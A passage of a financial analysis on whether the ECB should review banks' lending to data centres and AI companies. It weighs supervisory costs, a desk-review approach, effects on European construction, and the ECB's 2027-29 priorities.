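The ECB told finance ministers on 9 November that European banks "would not be immune" if the risks from indebted AI companies and private credit materialised. It was referring mainly to banks' close ties with non-bank financial firms and to general market conditions. A review of data centre loans would do little to address either. Inspectors might find that a bank had lent carefully to data centres and still miss its larger exposure through funds. The yearly private credit reports that the ECB reportedly wants from more than 20 banks are better suited to finding that exposure.

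#### Inspectors' time

Inspections take supervisors away from other work, such as the campaigns the ECB had already planned on cybersecurity and outside technology providers. A bank that cannot recover from a cyberattack might deserve an inspection more than one with a few large data centre loans.

The ECB has also promised to make supervision less burdensome. In June it announced it would scrap around 40 of roughly 130 reports that it considered out of date, according to The Business Times' *ECB cuts banks’ reporting duties, softens governance expectations* (2026). Agence Europe's *European banks must strengthen resilience against geopolitical risks, says Frank Elderson* reports that Elderson, a member of the ECB's Executive Board, argued that simpler supervision would help supervisors "focus on the main risks". Banks could use this argument against a data centre review, since the known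 lending is small. Supervisors could respond that dropping outdated reports gives them time to study a new and fast-growing business.

Supervisors could keep the cost down by starting with a desk review. Where several banks have lent to the same project, they could compare the banks' estimates of its default risk and value. If one bank put the chance of default at 0.5% and another at 3%, at least one of them would have to explain its estimate. Supervisors could then send inspectors only to the banks whose estimates stood out. Judging by the ECB's commercial property campaign, a desk review alone would probably change less than one followed by inspections.

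#### Would it slow down building in Europe?

The European Union wants more data centres, and a review could make banks less willing to finance them. At least one lender had already taken the ECB's questions in February as a signal to be cautious about such loans. A bank that expects inspectors to criticise a loan can most easily avoid the criticism by turning the borrower away, even if the loan is sound.

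Suppose the bank in the example responds to a review by lending €600 million instead of €700 million. The yearly payment would fall to about €52 million, which the owner could still afford after the 30% fall in income. Even if the owner defaulted for another reason, a forced sale would leave only about €10 million unpaid. But the owner would have to put in another €100 million of its own, and its first-year income after interest would fall from 12.7% to 11% of the money it had put in. Some projects would not go ahead on those terms.

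Whether losing those projects would be bad for Europe depends on how much they were needed. If income could fall by 30% because too many companies were building data centres at once, a somewhat slower pace would save owners and lenders money. GlobalCapital's *Bankers reassess funding AI and data centres amid building race* describes loan bankers as wary of overbuilding in Europe. If demand for computing keeps growing quickly, the projects that banks turned down would have been profitable, and European companies might have to rent more of their computing from abroad.

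The ECB does not think its rules hold back lending in general. Elderson said that prudential rules did not hold back lending to the real economy. In its overview for the finance ministers, the ECB wrote that banks had enough capital to lend more, and that weak demand and banks' own view of the risks had largely determined lending to companies in recent years. It based this partly on its survey of banks. The ECB has an interest in this conclusion, and the finding covers companies of every kind. Data centre developers are unusual borrowers because they want very large loans and their demand has been strong.

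If a review made European banks more cautious, it might slow building in Europe less than feared, because many of the largest known data centre loans from BNP Paribas, Société Générale and ING went to campuses in the United States. Part of the effect would fall on those American projects, and the banks would have more room to lend in Europe. Developers in Europe can also borrow from bond investors and private credit funds, although smaller developers may find this harder or more expensive.

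How supervisors handle a review may matter more than whether they hold one. If they suddenly pressed banks to stop lending, they could leave half-built sites without money, which would cause the losses they want to prevent. If inspectors instead asked for better valuations and earlier provisions, banks could keep financing good projects and charge more for doubtful ones. A short review with clear limits would also spare banks a long period of guessing what the ECB wanted.

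### The ECB's priorities for 2027-29

On 19 November, thirteen days after the news of a possible review, the ECB published its plan for the next three years, *Supervisory priorities 2027-29* (2026). In the headline of its press release, the ECB summarised the focus as "banks' financial and operational resilience". Financial resilience is broad enough to cover an examination of how banks value data centres and provide for losses on them, as well as an examination of almost any other type of loan.

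The three-year plan is an unreliable guide to what supervisors will ask about AI lending. The ECB did not single out data centres or AI companies as borrowers in its plan for 2026-28, yet within about three months supervisors were asking banks about such loans. The ECB also reviews its priorities every year, as PwC Legal notes, so it could add a subject in late 2027 if lending grew or a large project failed.

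The decision to keep overall capital requirements broadly stable for 2027 does not rule out a review. If inspections began in January 2027 and took the average 29 weeks, the final reports would arrive around the end of July. Supervisors could then use them in their yearly assessment of each bank, which would normally affect the capital requirements for 2028. They could act sooner if they found a serious problem, for instance by ordering a bank to increase its provisions.

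The ECB made another public statement on 1 December, at a hearing of the European Parliament's Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs (2026). But it can start a review without announcing it publicly. It begins an inspection by notifying the bank concerned, so bankers may learn of its decision well before anyone else.
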